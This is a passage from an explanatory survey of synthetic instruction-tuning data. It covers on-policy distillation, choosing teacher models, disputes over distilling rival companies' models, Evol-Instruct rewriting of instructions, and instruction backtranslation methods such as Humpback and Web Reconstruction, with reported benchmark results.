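If student A from the table suggests a tiger, its reward is log 0.02 − log 0.33, or about −2.8. If it suggests a cat, the reward is about +0.4. The average reward over the student's own responses is the negative of the reverse KL, so training lowers the reverse KL. Student B does better by this measure (0.58 against 0.68). Reverse KL penalizes a student more for writing what the teacher wouldn't than for leaving out some of what the teacher would.

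The scores also help locate a mistake. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, but the correct answer was zero because the ice would melt. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from what came before. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole response as wrong without showing where the error was.

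On-policy distillation makes training take much less computation. The Qwen3 team started with a student model that solved 55.0 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab then ran a similar experiment. It first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to a score of 60 percent, using 400,000 problems with another model's solutions. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 problems raised the score to 70 percent. The lab estimates that reaching 70 percent by more fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions would have taken about 2 million problems in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation, assuming the earlier trend continued.

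Ordinary distillation is still useful. In on-policy distillation, a student can't earn a reward for something it never writes, so Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned its students on generated text. The on-policy method also requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, whereas Alpaca needed only the teacher's answers. On-policy scoring can be unreliable on long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research on the method's failures.

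The teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a Qwen3 assistant on a mix of company documents and chat data, which cut its score on an instruction-following test from 85 to 79 percent. The lab then used the original assistant as the teacher, and the score recovered to 83 percent while the student kept what it had learned about the company.

### Is a stronger teacher a better one?

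Answers from a stronger model do not always train a better student, though most developers assumed they did until Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this for ordinary fine-tuning in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions, trained five small base models on the answers, and measured each student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The largest model in a family was often not the best teacher. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters taught better than the version with 27 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion taught better than the one with 405 billion. Students also did relatively well with teachers from their own family.

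In a comparison on a different set of 100,000 instructions, GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers. Its student averaged 5.7 percent over the two tests, while the best student, taught by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, averaged 16.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that the GPT model acting as judge gave lower scores to GPT-4's shorter answers. Length can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4's student also came last on the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for it.

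They explain the general pattern by compatibility, comparing a large teacher's answers to a college textbook in a primary school. To predict how well a teacher will do, they combine the quality of its answers with how surprising the student finds them:

score = r / (1 + βL)

Here r is the average rating that a reward model gives the answers, L is the student's average loss on them before training, and β, which is set to 3, controls how much the loss counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have a rating of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a rating of 9 and a loss of 0.6. The first teacher scores 10 / 4 = 2.5 and the second 9 / 2.8 = 3.2, so the second should teach better despite its lower-rated answers.

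Across the five students, this score's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the actual results. The reward model's rating of quality alone reached 0.87, so adding compatibility made little difference except when comparing closely matched teachers, such as those in the same model family.

Xu and colleagues didn't study mathematics or complex reasoning in depth. The later evidence there is mixed:

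- *OpenThoughts* (2025) found QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. Its students were more accurate by an average of 1.9 percent on code and 2.6 percent on mathematics, although DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model on most tests and beats QwQ-32B by 23 percent on one set of exam problems.
- *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared the same two teachers with a newer version of DeepSeek-R1, using prompts from the OpenThoughts collection. The newer version was the strongest of the three, and it produced the best student.
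- *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, reports different results for different stages of training. In pretraining, students learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, which includes SFT, they benefited from the more capable teacher.

For instruction data, a stronger teacher is a reasonable first choice, but exceptions are common enough to make a small trial worthwhile. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes a method that measures how well only 200 sample solutions from each of six candidate teachers suit the student. The teachers it picked did nearly as well as the best in the pool. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) used a different score to choose teachers, and their students did 7 percent better on grade-school mathematics problems and 2 percent better on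 a harder set than students of the best-performing candidate.

A stronger teacher doesn't always work better in on-policy distillation either. Thinking Machines Lab used an 8-billion-parameter teacher in their mathematics experiment because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) describes the trade-off between a teacher's competence and its fit with the student as an open question, and warns that a teacher chosen for being the most confident can still be wrong.

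### Who may train on a model's answers?

Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca because LLaMA's license was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and they hadn't designed adequate safety measures. They still published the training data. The Vicuna Team released their model but not the ShareGPT conversations used to train it.

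Such terms are still in force. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competitors, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission, according to a Reuters investigation published in AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation itself isn't illegal, and developers in many countries use it, so the dispute is mostly about distilling models from companies that forbid it.

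In 2026 distillation became a dispute between governments. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complained in February of large-scale distillation of their models, and that Anthropic said Chinese labs had 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns.

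In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in violation of the providers' terms. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique, but they describe its role in these firms' development strategy as "core—not merely a supplement." They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. They advise American companies to watch for suspicious usage and, when they suspect distillation, to alter their models' answers subtly to make them less useful as training data.

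Some of the dates in the notice conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out in January. The conflict is a reason for caution about the notice's details, though it doesn't refute the broader accusation.

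In November 2026, Reuters described more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into industry. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. The government documents encourage distillation in general but don't tell companies to distill American models. When US officials raised the issue at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete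 commitments.

### How much can outputs alone provide?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a frontier model's outputs give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, but that their effect has been "oversold". Even Kratsios said the resulting models don't have the full capabilities of the American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

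Experiments show that a model can learn much of a specific skill from another model's outputs alone. Thinking Machines Lab cite two older Qwen models trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.5 percent on the AIME 2024 problems, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached 69.7 percent. The larger model scored much higher with the same teacher, so the gain depends heavily on the base model, which a developer has to build or obtain some other way. This supports the view that distillation is one factor among several.

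The best argument for copying a stronger model is that it takes far less computation than reinforcement learning, which spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled it back into its own base model, the second step needed 50 to 100 times less computation. But the lab had the teacher's token probabilities and a student identical to the teacher's starting point. A company that has only a rival's text and a different base model should expect a smaller saving.

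Opinions also differ on what would happen if American companies stopped the practice. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now strong enough to be teachers. A developer who uses one doesn't need access to Claude or GPT, and can also get the token probabilities that on-policy distillation requires.

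## How can easy instructions be rewritten into hard ones?

A stronger teacher improves the answers in a dataset but leaves the instructions as easy as they were. When people rated a sample of Alpaca's instructions for difficulty, the average was only 3.15 out of 10. Evol-Instruct, which researchers at Microsoft and Peking University released in April 2023, has a model rewrite each instruction several times and make it slightly harder each time. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, give two reasons for using a model: people write few difficult instructions, and they tire when they have to write many. (This is a different Xu from the one whose group compared 20 teachers.)

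### Six ways to rewrite an instruction

In each round, the program picks one of six prompts at random and gives it to the rewriting model together with the instruction. Five of the prompts describe in-depth operations, which make the instruction harder:

- Add constraints: include one more requirement.
- Deepen: increase the depth and breadth of the question.
- Concretize: replace general concepts with more specific ones.
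- Add reasoning steps: if the task takes little thought, ask explicitly for several steps.
- Complicate the input: attach material the answer must deal with, such as program code, a database table or a web page.

The sixth prompt, for in-breadth evolving, asks for a completely new instruction in the same domain, about as long and difficult as the old one but on a rarer subject.

In the in-depth prompts, Xu and colleagues ask for a version that is "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT but that people can still understand and answer. Four of these prompts allow only 10 to 20 added words, while the prompt for complicating the input sets no limit because it has to leave room for data. They wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalize worse.

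Here is an invented example that starts from "Write a packing list for a trip."

| Round | Operation | Rewritten instruction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add constraints | Write a packing list for a trip, using only items that fit in one carry-on bag of at most 7 kilograms. | Kept |
| 2 | Concretize | Write a packing list for a five-day hiking trip in the highlands of Iceland in early October, using only items that fit in one carry-on bag of at most 7 kilograms. | Kept |
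| 3 | Deepen | The same text, with "Create" in place of "Write" | Rejected, because it asks for nothing new |
| 4 | Add reasoning steps | The text from round 2, plus: "Give the weight of each item and a running total, then explain what you left out." | Kept |

If the program had picked the in-breadth prompt in one of these rounds, the topic might have changed from the trip to Iceland to a list of equipment for rescuing books from a flooded library. An instruction has a (5/6)⁴, or 48 percent, chance of avoiding that prompt for four rounds, so about half of the starting instructions change subject at some point.

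After each rewrite, the same model answers the new instruction. The program discards the rewrite in any of four cases:

1. ChatGPT judges that the new instruction has the same requirements, depth and breadth as the old one.
2. The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that the model couldn't do the task.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
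4. The instruction contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

The old version then goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round. The tests don't check whether the answer is correct or directly check whether the new instruction is harder. They can also reject good examples. A request for a two-line apology to a neighbor would probably fail, because a good answer is short and contains "sorry".

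### The WizardLM experiment

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of rewriting on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, using ChatGPT both to rewrite the instructions and to answer them. This took about 624,000 calls to ChatGPT, or three per instruction per round (presumably one each to rewrite, compare and answer). The final dataset had 250,000 examples, including the originals. It would have had 260,000 if every rewrite had passed, so the tests seem to have removed only about 5 percent of the rewrites.

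The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA on 70,000 examples drawn at random from the 250,000, to match the number of ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, and called the result WizardLM. In the first version of the paper, *WizardLM* (2023), the model had 7 billion parameters, and people compared its answers with those of other assistants. The main test was 218 tasks collected from sources such as GitHub, Reddit and Twitter. WizardLM beat Vicuna by 12.4 percentage points on this test, but by only 3.8 points, or about three questions, on Vicuna's own 80 questions.

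WizardLM lost to ChatGPT overall, winning 28.0 percent of the comparisons to ChatGPT's 40.8 percent, but on the hardest tasks it won 42.9 percent to ChatGPT's 35.0 percent. This is weak evidence that WizardLM overtook ChatGPT, its teacher model, on those tasks. Even with all 218 tasks, chance could shift such a gap by about 12 points in either direction, and the hard tasks were only some of them. When GPT-4 judged the hard tasks, it rated ChatGPT higher.

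### Are evolved instructions better than human ones?

The claim that evolved instructions are superior to human-created ones appears in the 2023 abstract but not in the abstract of the 2024 conference version. The comparison with Vicuna only partly supports this claim. The two datasets are the same size and ChatGPT wrote the answers in both, so they differ mainly in their instructions. But the researchers built the main test themselves and gave it an even spread of difficulty, because they considered existing tests too easy. Such a test suits a model trained on hard instructions, and that model's lead over Vicuna nearly disappeared on Vicuna's questions.

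The conference version has better evidence. Xu and colleagues expanded the Alpaca data to 70,000 examples, replaced its answers with ChatGPT's, and trained 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on this and other datasets. The table's average covers nine benchmarks, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming problems) and AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
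|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca with ChatGPT's answers | 43.44 | 8.35 | 9.2 | 33.25 |
| ShareGPT conversations (Vicuna) | 54.60 | 24.34 | 12.5 | 70.43 |
| Evolved Alpaca (WizardLM) | 58.96 | 37.15 | 24.0 | 75.31 |
| Evolved ShareGPT | 61.87 | 31.46 | 25.0 | 86.32 |

The gap between the two Alpaca rows is the best evidence that the rewriting works, since the teacher and the amount of data are the same. Programs score the mathematics and programming answers, so a judge's preference for long or elaborate answers can't explain those gains. The last row complicates the claim about human instructions, because instructions from real users were a better starting point than Alpaca's generated ones, except in mathematics, which is less common in ShareGPT. The best training data came from people's questions that a model had made harder. Choosing better seeds helped more than adding data, since training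 on all 250,000 evolved Alpaca examples raised the average only to 60.30.

Human raters gave Alpaca's instructions an average difficulty of 3.15 out of 10. The averages after each of the four rounds of rewriting were 5.51, 5.86, 6.49 and 6.82, so nearly two thirds of the increase came in the first round. ShareGPT's instructions averaged 4.55. Models trained on data from a single round also did better with each later round.

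### Can a model design the rewriting rules?

The ways to make a task harder depend on its subject. A stricter limit on running time makes sense for a programming task but not for a request for travel advice, so people had to write new rules for each field. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a model for this work too in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts with a general prompt that has the rewriting model list ways to make an instruction harder, plan which to use, carry out the plan and review the result.

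A second model, the optimizer, then improves the prompt. It reads a batch of instructions that have gone through several rewrites and looks for problems, such as irrelevant details or contradictions with the original problem. It proposes several revised prompts, and the program keeps the one with the fewest failed rewrites on a separate set of instructions. The program detects failures from the model's answers. For example, an answer that asks the user to "please provide" something suggests that the rewrite lost key information. The cycle repeats until the failure rate stops falling or the program reaches a maximum number of steps. The model then rewrites the whole dataset.

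Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4 in both roles and compared the new rules with hand-written ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and, for programming, a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model.

| Test | Original data | Hand-written rules | Automatic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.51 |
| AlpacaEval | 84.08 | 86.67 | 84.41 |
| GSM8K | 56.90 | 63.15 | 70.74 |
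| HumanEval | 57.90 | 61.59 | 65.85 |

The automatic rules did best on three of the four tests, and on all four when the researchers trained larger student models. The advantage was greatest in mathematics. In conversation, the hand-written rules slightly lowered the MT-Bench score, perhaps because the original data were ShareGPT conversations, which are already harder than Alpaca's instructions. In a test on GSM8K, scores fell quickly after 12 optimization steps, possibly because unnecessary rules had accumulated in the prompt.

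### Smaller models as rewriters

Most projects used the strongest available model for rewriting. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared smaller and larger rewriters, using Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 7 and 72 billion. Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the answers, so only the instructions differed. The researchers trained six base models on each dataset, giving twelve comparisons between a small rewriter and a large one.

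The small rewriter's data produced the better student in eleven of the twelve comparisons on IFEval, which tests whether answers meet requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The average gain was 2.4 points. It did so in ten comparisons on GSM8K and nine on HumanEval, with average gains of under 2 points. The differences are modest, but small models are also much cheaper to run.

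Hui and colleagues think the large models follow the rewriting prompt too closely. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave its top choice of token a higher probability at each step than the 8-billion-parameter one did, so its rewrites varied less. The small model also raised the difficulty faster, producing more complex instructions in its second round than the large model did in its third.

This rapid increase in difficulty became a problem in the third round, when a model judge rated nearly 70 percent of the small Llama's rewrites of Alpaca "very hard". The student trained on them scored much lower on instruction following and programming, though its mathematics held up. Students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters also did slightly better on IFEval when trained on the large model's easier rewrites. The small models' advantage may therefore come partly from reaching a useful level of difficulty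 sooner.

Zeng and colleagues had found the opposite on GSM8K, where the score was 70.7 with GPT-4 as the rewriter and 64.4 with GPT-3.5. But in their method the rewriting model apparently wrote the answers too, so GPT-4's better answers could explain the difference.

### Does added difficulty still help?

Evol-Instruct doesn't always make a task harder. In *CodeEvo* (2025), which proposes a rival method, five people with programming experience rated the difficulty of coding tasks from 1 to 5. Evol-Instruct's rewrites were harder than the originals on average, but not consistently. *Loong* (2025) found a clearer effect with advanced physics questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 92.0 percent correctly when a model had written them from a few examples, 83.0 percent when they came from Self-Instruct and 62.0 percent when they came from Evol-Instruct. Flawed questions or wrong reference answers could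 explain some of that drop. *Tag-Evol* (2025) tries to control difficulty more directly by replacing general rules such as "add a constraint" with specific topics taken from the seed data, such as exponential correlation. Instructions get harder as the model has to include more of these topics.

Harder examples are not necessarily more useful. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranked examples by how difficult they were for a model and by how much they helped when shown in a prompt, and the two rankings agreed only partly.

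*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested Evol-Instruct in reinforcement learning on 4,000 real user prompts. The student, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged 50.51 on three instruction-following benchmarks after training on the original prompts and 50.24 after training on the evolved ones. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the extra difficulty didn't help. This kind of training relies on score differences between the student's answers to the same prompt, so the student learns almost nothing when its answers are all equally good or equally bad.

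The researchers therefore had an 8-billion-parameter model compare two of the student's answers to a prompt and add a constraint to the prompt only when the answers were about equally good. One prompt asked for a friendly email telling an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note, and every answer got full marks. After the model added a requirement to name the specific policy, the scores varied again. The method raised the benchmark average to 51.96. Adding constraints to every prompt eliminated nearly all of the gain.

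Rewriting did help in *VeriEvol* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project on mathematics questions about images whose team includes three of the original WizardLM researchers. The team started from questions that were mostly too easy, used different rewriting rules for different kinds of image, and rejected questions that a model could answer without seeing the image. The rewritten questions raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average over five benchmarks by 2.93 points in supervised fine-tuning and by 1.82 in later reinforcement learning. With the same number of fine-tuning examples, two rounds of rewriting beat one by 1.37 points.

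Li and colleagues also added a check on answers, which the original Evol-Instruct lacks. Several attempts at a solution have to agree, and a verifier looks for evidence against the answer, partly by running code. Restricting reinforcement learning to answers that passed added another 2.06 points, slightly more than the harder questions had added.

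## Can instructions be written for text that people have already produced?

Evol-Instruct makes instructions harder, but a model still writes every response, as in Self-Instruct and distillation. Yet people have already published a huge amount of explanation and advice, and some of it would make a good response if only someone had asked for it. Instruction backtranslation has a model write the missing instruction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), a group at Meta, introduced it that August in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. (This is a different Li from the one behind VeriEvol.)

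The idea comes from machine translation. Training a system to translate English into German requires pairs of matching sentences, but developers have far more German text without translations than with them. So they use a German-to-English system to translate the extra text. Each new pair has machine-translated English as the input and human-written German as the output. Mistakes in the English do limited harm because the system is learning to write German. Supervised fine-tuning has the same asymmetry because the loss is computed only on the response.

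Li and colleagues assume that some text on the web would be an ideal answer to some instruction, and that a model can work out that instruction.

### From web page to training pair

The method starts with 3,200 seeds from OpenAssistant, the public collection of conversations by volunteers. Each is the opening exchange of an English conversation, with the response that people ranked highest. The rest takes four steps:

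1. Fine-tune two copies of a LLaMA base model on the seeds. The forward model learns p(response | instruction), as in ordinary fine-tuning. The backward model learns p(instruction | response) from the same pairs.
2. Collect passages from the web and have the backward model write an instruction for each. Li and colleagues used 502,000 passages from ClueWeb, a collection of popular web pages. Each passage is the text under one heading and has 600 to 3,000 characters.
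3. Have the forward model rate every pair from 1 to 5, and keep the best.
4. Fine-tune the base model on the seeds plus the selected pairs. Use this better model to rate all the pairs again, then train the final model on the new selection.

The method is a form of self-alignment because LLaMA does all the writing and rating, without a stronger teacher.

In the rating prompt, a 5 means the text looks as if an expert assistant wrote it for this user, with no irrelevant sentences. A 3 is for a complete and helpful answer that reads like a blog post or search result. A 1 is for text that is incomplete or off topic, or that contains advertising or navigation links. The model gives a brief reason before the score. The model has no source to check facts against, so a well-written but false answer can get a 5.

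*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a later run of these steps, which used Llama 2 as the base model and pages from Dolma, an open collection. In one example, the passage is a single sentence in which Apple announces that it has completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The backward model wrote an instruction to write a press release for Apple about the acquisition. The pair scored 5, so the program kept it.

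Another passage comes from a blog about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra. It opens with a notice that the reader is browsing a tag archive and congratulations to a conductor on an award, then describes the orchestra's 1990 trip to the Soviet Union and Hungary and the two recordings made on the way. The backward model generated a question about when the orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe and whether it made any recordings. The passage answers that question, but the pair got a score of 1, presumably because of the clutter around the answer. The program rejected the whole pair, since this kind of filter can't remove the clutter and keep the rest.

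Even a good web passage doesn't sound quite like an assistant, so Li and colleagues added a tag to every training example. The seeds were tagged "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." and the web pairs "Answer with knowledge from web search." In a small test, the final model did best with both tags in its prompt, with a win rate of 66.5 percent. It scored 62.7 percent with only the assistant tag, and a model trained without tags scored 60.0 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the benefit is plausible but not certain.

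### How good is the filter?

After the second round of rating, 41,821 pairs, about 8 percent of the total, had the top score of 4.5 or more. About 153,000 others scored at least 4 but less than 4.5.

To check the ratings, one of the researchers labeled 250 pairs by hand and considered a fifth of them high quality. The table shows how well different models picked out those pairs.

| Model doing the rating | Share of its picks that were good | Share of the good pairs it found |
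|---|---|---|
| Trained on seeds only | 44% | 9% |
| After one round of selection | 52% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |

Picking at random would give 20 percent in the middle column. LLaMA did better, but nearly half of what it selected in the second round still fell short of the researcher's standard.

The filter was mediocre but essential. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on unfiltered pairs, adding more pairs brought no improvement, and without the seeds, adding more sometimes made the model worse. With filtered pairs, the win rate rose steadily as the data grew. The second assumption therefore holds for only a minority of passages, which the filter has to find.

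The researchers also trained the model on each source separately. The filtered web pairs improved it but did no better than the human seeds. Training on both gave much better results than training on either alone. The researchers explain that the seeds show how an assistant should answer, while the web text covers a wider range of subjects.

### The Humpback models

Li and colleagues called their final models Humpback. The table shows win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4. Guanaco is a LLaMA model trained on OpenAssistant data, and the LIMA model was trained on the LIMA dataset.

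| Model | Source of the responses | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback 65B | Web pages, plus 3,200 OpenAssistant seeds | 45,000 | 83.7% |
| Guanaco 65B | OpenAssistant | 9,000 | 71.8% |
| LIMA 65B | Online communities and hired or in-house writers | 1,000 | 62.7% |
| Vicuna 33B | OpenAI's models | 140,000 | 89.0% |
| WizardLM 13B | OpenAI's models | 190,000 | 86.3% |

Guanaco is the most useful comparison, because its data came from the same source as Humpback's seeds and included nearly three times as many human examples. The web pairs are therefore the most likely reason for Humpback's 12-point lead. Length may explain some of the lead, because the selected web passages are about 55 percent longer than the seed responses and this version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for length. Distillation still produced better scores with much smaller models.

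In a separate comparison, people preferred Humpback's answers to those of LIMA, Guanaco, text-davinci-003 and Claude. The result for Claude is surprising, because Claude's AlpacaEval score (88.4 percent) was higher than Humpback's. The two tests used different prompts, which might explain the difference. The raters may also have shared the researchers' tastes, because Li and colleagues chose 29 raters from 1,000 applicants partly for agreeing with the research team on ten trial comparisons.

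Knowledge tests gave mixed results. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, the training raised the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 54.8 to 59.0 when the prompt contained no examples. But the model had scored 63.4 before the training when its prompt contained five solved questions, so the training mostly helped it answer without examples rather than adding knowledge. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the same model's accuracy fell from 82.8 to 78.9, and the 33-billion-parameter model's fell by almost eight points.

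Humpback improved on 41 of 251 test prompts where a model trained only on the seeds had failed. Thirty of these were requests for information or advice, which web pages often provide. Only three were reasoning problems, and in the printed example Humpback's answer was still wrong. The problem was to find the average speed of someone who runs a three-mile course twice, in 20 and 25 minutes. The seed model left out the second lap and answered 4 miles per hour. Humpback got the distance right but divided wrongly and answered 13.33, further from the correct answer of 8. It also failed at tasks with unusual formats, such as drawing a cat from text characters, for which the web passages contained few examples.

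### How much of the human text should remain?

Humpback learned from web passages exactly as people had written them, as did the models in an earlier project, *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, April 2023). The researchers gave text-davinci-003 a passage and asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" For a cheerful paragraph about dipping pizza rolls in ranch dressing, the model wrote "Describe your favorite snack food."

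LongForm has 15,000 such pairs, 5,000 from Wikipedia and 10,000 from the wider web. For the web texts, the researchers considered only pages with at least three upvotes on Reddit. They sorted these into 10,000 groups by content and took one page from each, so that news stories wouldn't dominate. They attached a note about length, such as "Respond briefly", to 30 percent of the instructions. They then added about 12,700 examples from question-and-answer sites, how-to guides and academic datasets.

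Human checkers found 97 of 100 generated instructions relevant to their passages. Far fewer examples were judged valid in the audit of Self-Instruct, but that audit also covered the responses, and relevance is easier to achieve than validity. A LLaMA model trained on LongForm averaged 19.7 on recipes, stories and long answers to questions, compared with 14.6 for Alpaca. The score measures word overlap with human-written texts, which favors a model trained on such texts. The model also tended to answer simple questions at length, probably because it was trained on detailed passages such as news articles.

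LongForm didn't rate its pairs, yet Li and colleagues found that unfiltered pairs were useless. Reddit's users had already done some filtering, and text-davinci-003 was probably better at writing instructions than a LLaMA model trained on 3,200 examples. The tests also differed, since GPT-4 compared Humpback's answers with those of an assistant rather than with human prose.

Later methods changed the response as well:

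| Method | Who writes the instruction | What remains of the human text |
|---|---|---|
| LongForm | text-davinci-003 | The whole passage, unchanged |
| Humpback | LLaMA, trained on the seeds | The whole passage, unchanged |
| Back-and-forth translation | Llama 2, trained on the seeds | Facts and some wording, in a response that a chat model rewrites |
| Web Reconstruction | A trained assistant | Information for the response, or a page that forms part of the instruction |
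| FineInstructions | Real users, with a model filling in the details | Excerpts that make up at least 80 percent of the response |

### Rewriting the response

Nguyen and colleagues call their method back-and-forth translation. It follows the Humpback steps up to the rating, where 13.6 percent of the Dolma pairs got a 5. The researchers then give the instruction and the web passage to the assistant Llama-2-70B-chat and prompt it to improve the passage, copying text where possible and trying not to add new facts.

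In the orchestra example, the rewritten answer opens with the 1990 tour and both recordings, and keeps the congratulations to the conductor in a second paragraph. Without the passage, the same chat model dated the tour to 1971 and described a Grammy-winning Tchaikovsky recording that the passage doesn't mention. Here the human text supplied facts that the model lacked. But the model expanded the Shazam sentence into a full press release and, despite its instructions, made up quotations from the heads of both companies. That pair had the top score because it was rated before the rewriting.

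The table compares 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained on different data.

| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, filtered | 51,200 | 87.4% | 16.7% |
| Web passages, rewritten but not filtered | 51,200 | 90.5% | 17.4% |
| Web passages, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7% | 16.7% |
| ShareGPT conversations | 51,200 | 88.6% | 18.4% |
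| Web passages, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, answered without the passages | 25,600 | 87.6% | 17.8% |

On the original AlpacaEval, rewriting helped more than filtering, and rewritten passages made better training data than answers from the chat model's own knowledge. On AlpacaEval 2, these advantages shrink or disappear. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the AlpacaEval 2 scores are close together and that the judge, a GPT-4 model, may favor models trained on the output of OpenAI's models. But with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the last two rows were still nearly tied, at 17.6 and 17.5 percent. The case for using the web text therefore depends more on examples like the orchestra's than on win rates, which don't measure whether an answer is true.

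The backtranslated instructions were good, however. To compare only the instructions, the researchers had Llama-2-70B-chat answer instructions from several datasets. The filtered backtranslated instructions produced better student models than Alpaca's or Self-Instruct's. Instructions from ChatGPT's users were better still, even after the researchers removed the longest ones.

### Using the page as the question

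Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, rely on the human text even less. For a third of their data, a model writes an instruction to fit a web page, answers it from its own knowledge, and then revises the answer with information from the page. For the other two thirds, the model writes a request to rework the page, such as by summarizing it or extracting certain details, and then carries it out. The instruction in these examples includes the page itself, so clutter is no longer a defect but part of what the model must learn to handle.

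Making 100,000 instruction-response pairs with Web Reconstruction cost $38.57 using GPT-4o-mini. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated the data instead, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 28.2 over four tests of instruction following, compared with 13.7 for a student trained on plain backtranslation of the same pages. Backtranslation is at a disadvantage with raw pages because it must use them as they are. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses for both Web Reconstruction and a mix of instructions from existing datasets. The average was 33.7 with Web Reconstruction, 31.3 with the mix, and 35.6 with half of each dataset combined.

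One of the researchers' experiments suggests that the page contributes little to the answers written in the first way. Using the model's own draft as the response, without the revision, lowered the average on instruction following only from 28.4 to 27.9, and the average on a set of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming tests from 52.4 to 51.9. The change affected only a third of the data, but most of the value still evidently came from the model that wrote the responses, which makes the method closer to distillation than to backtranslation.

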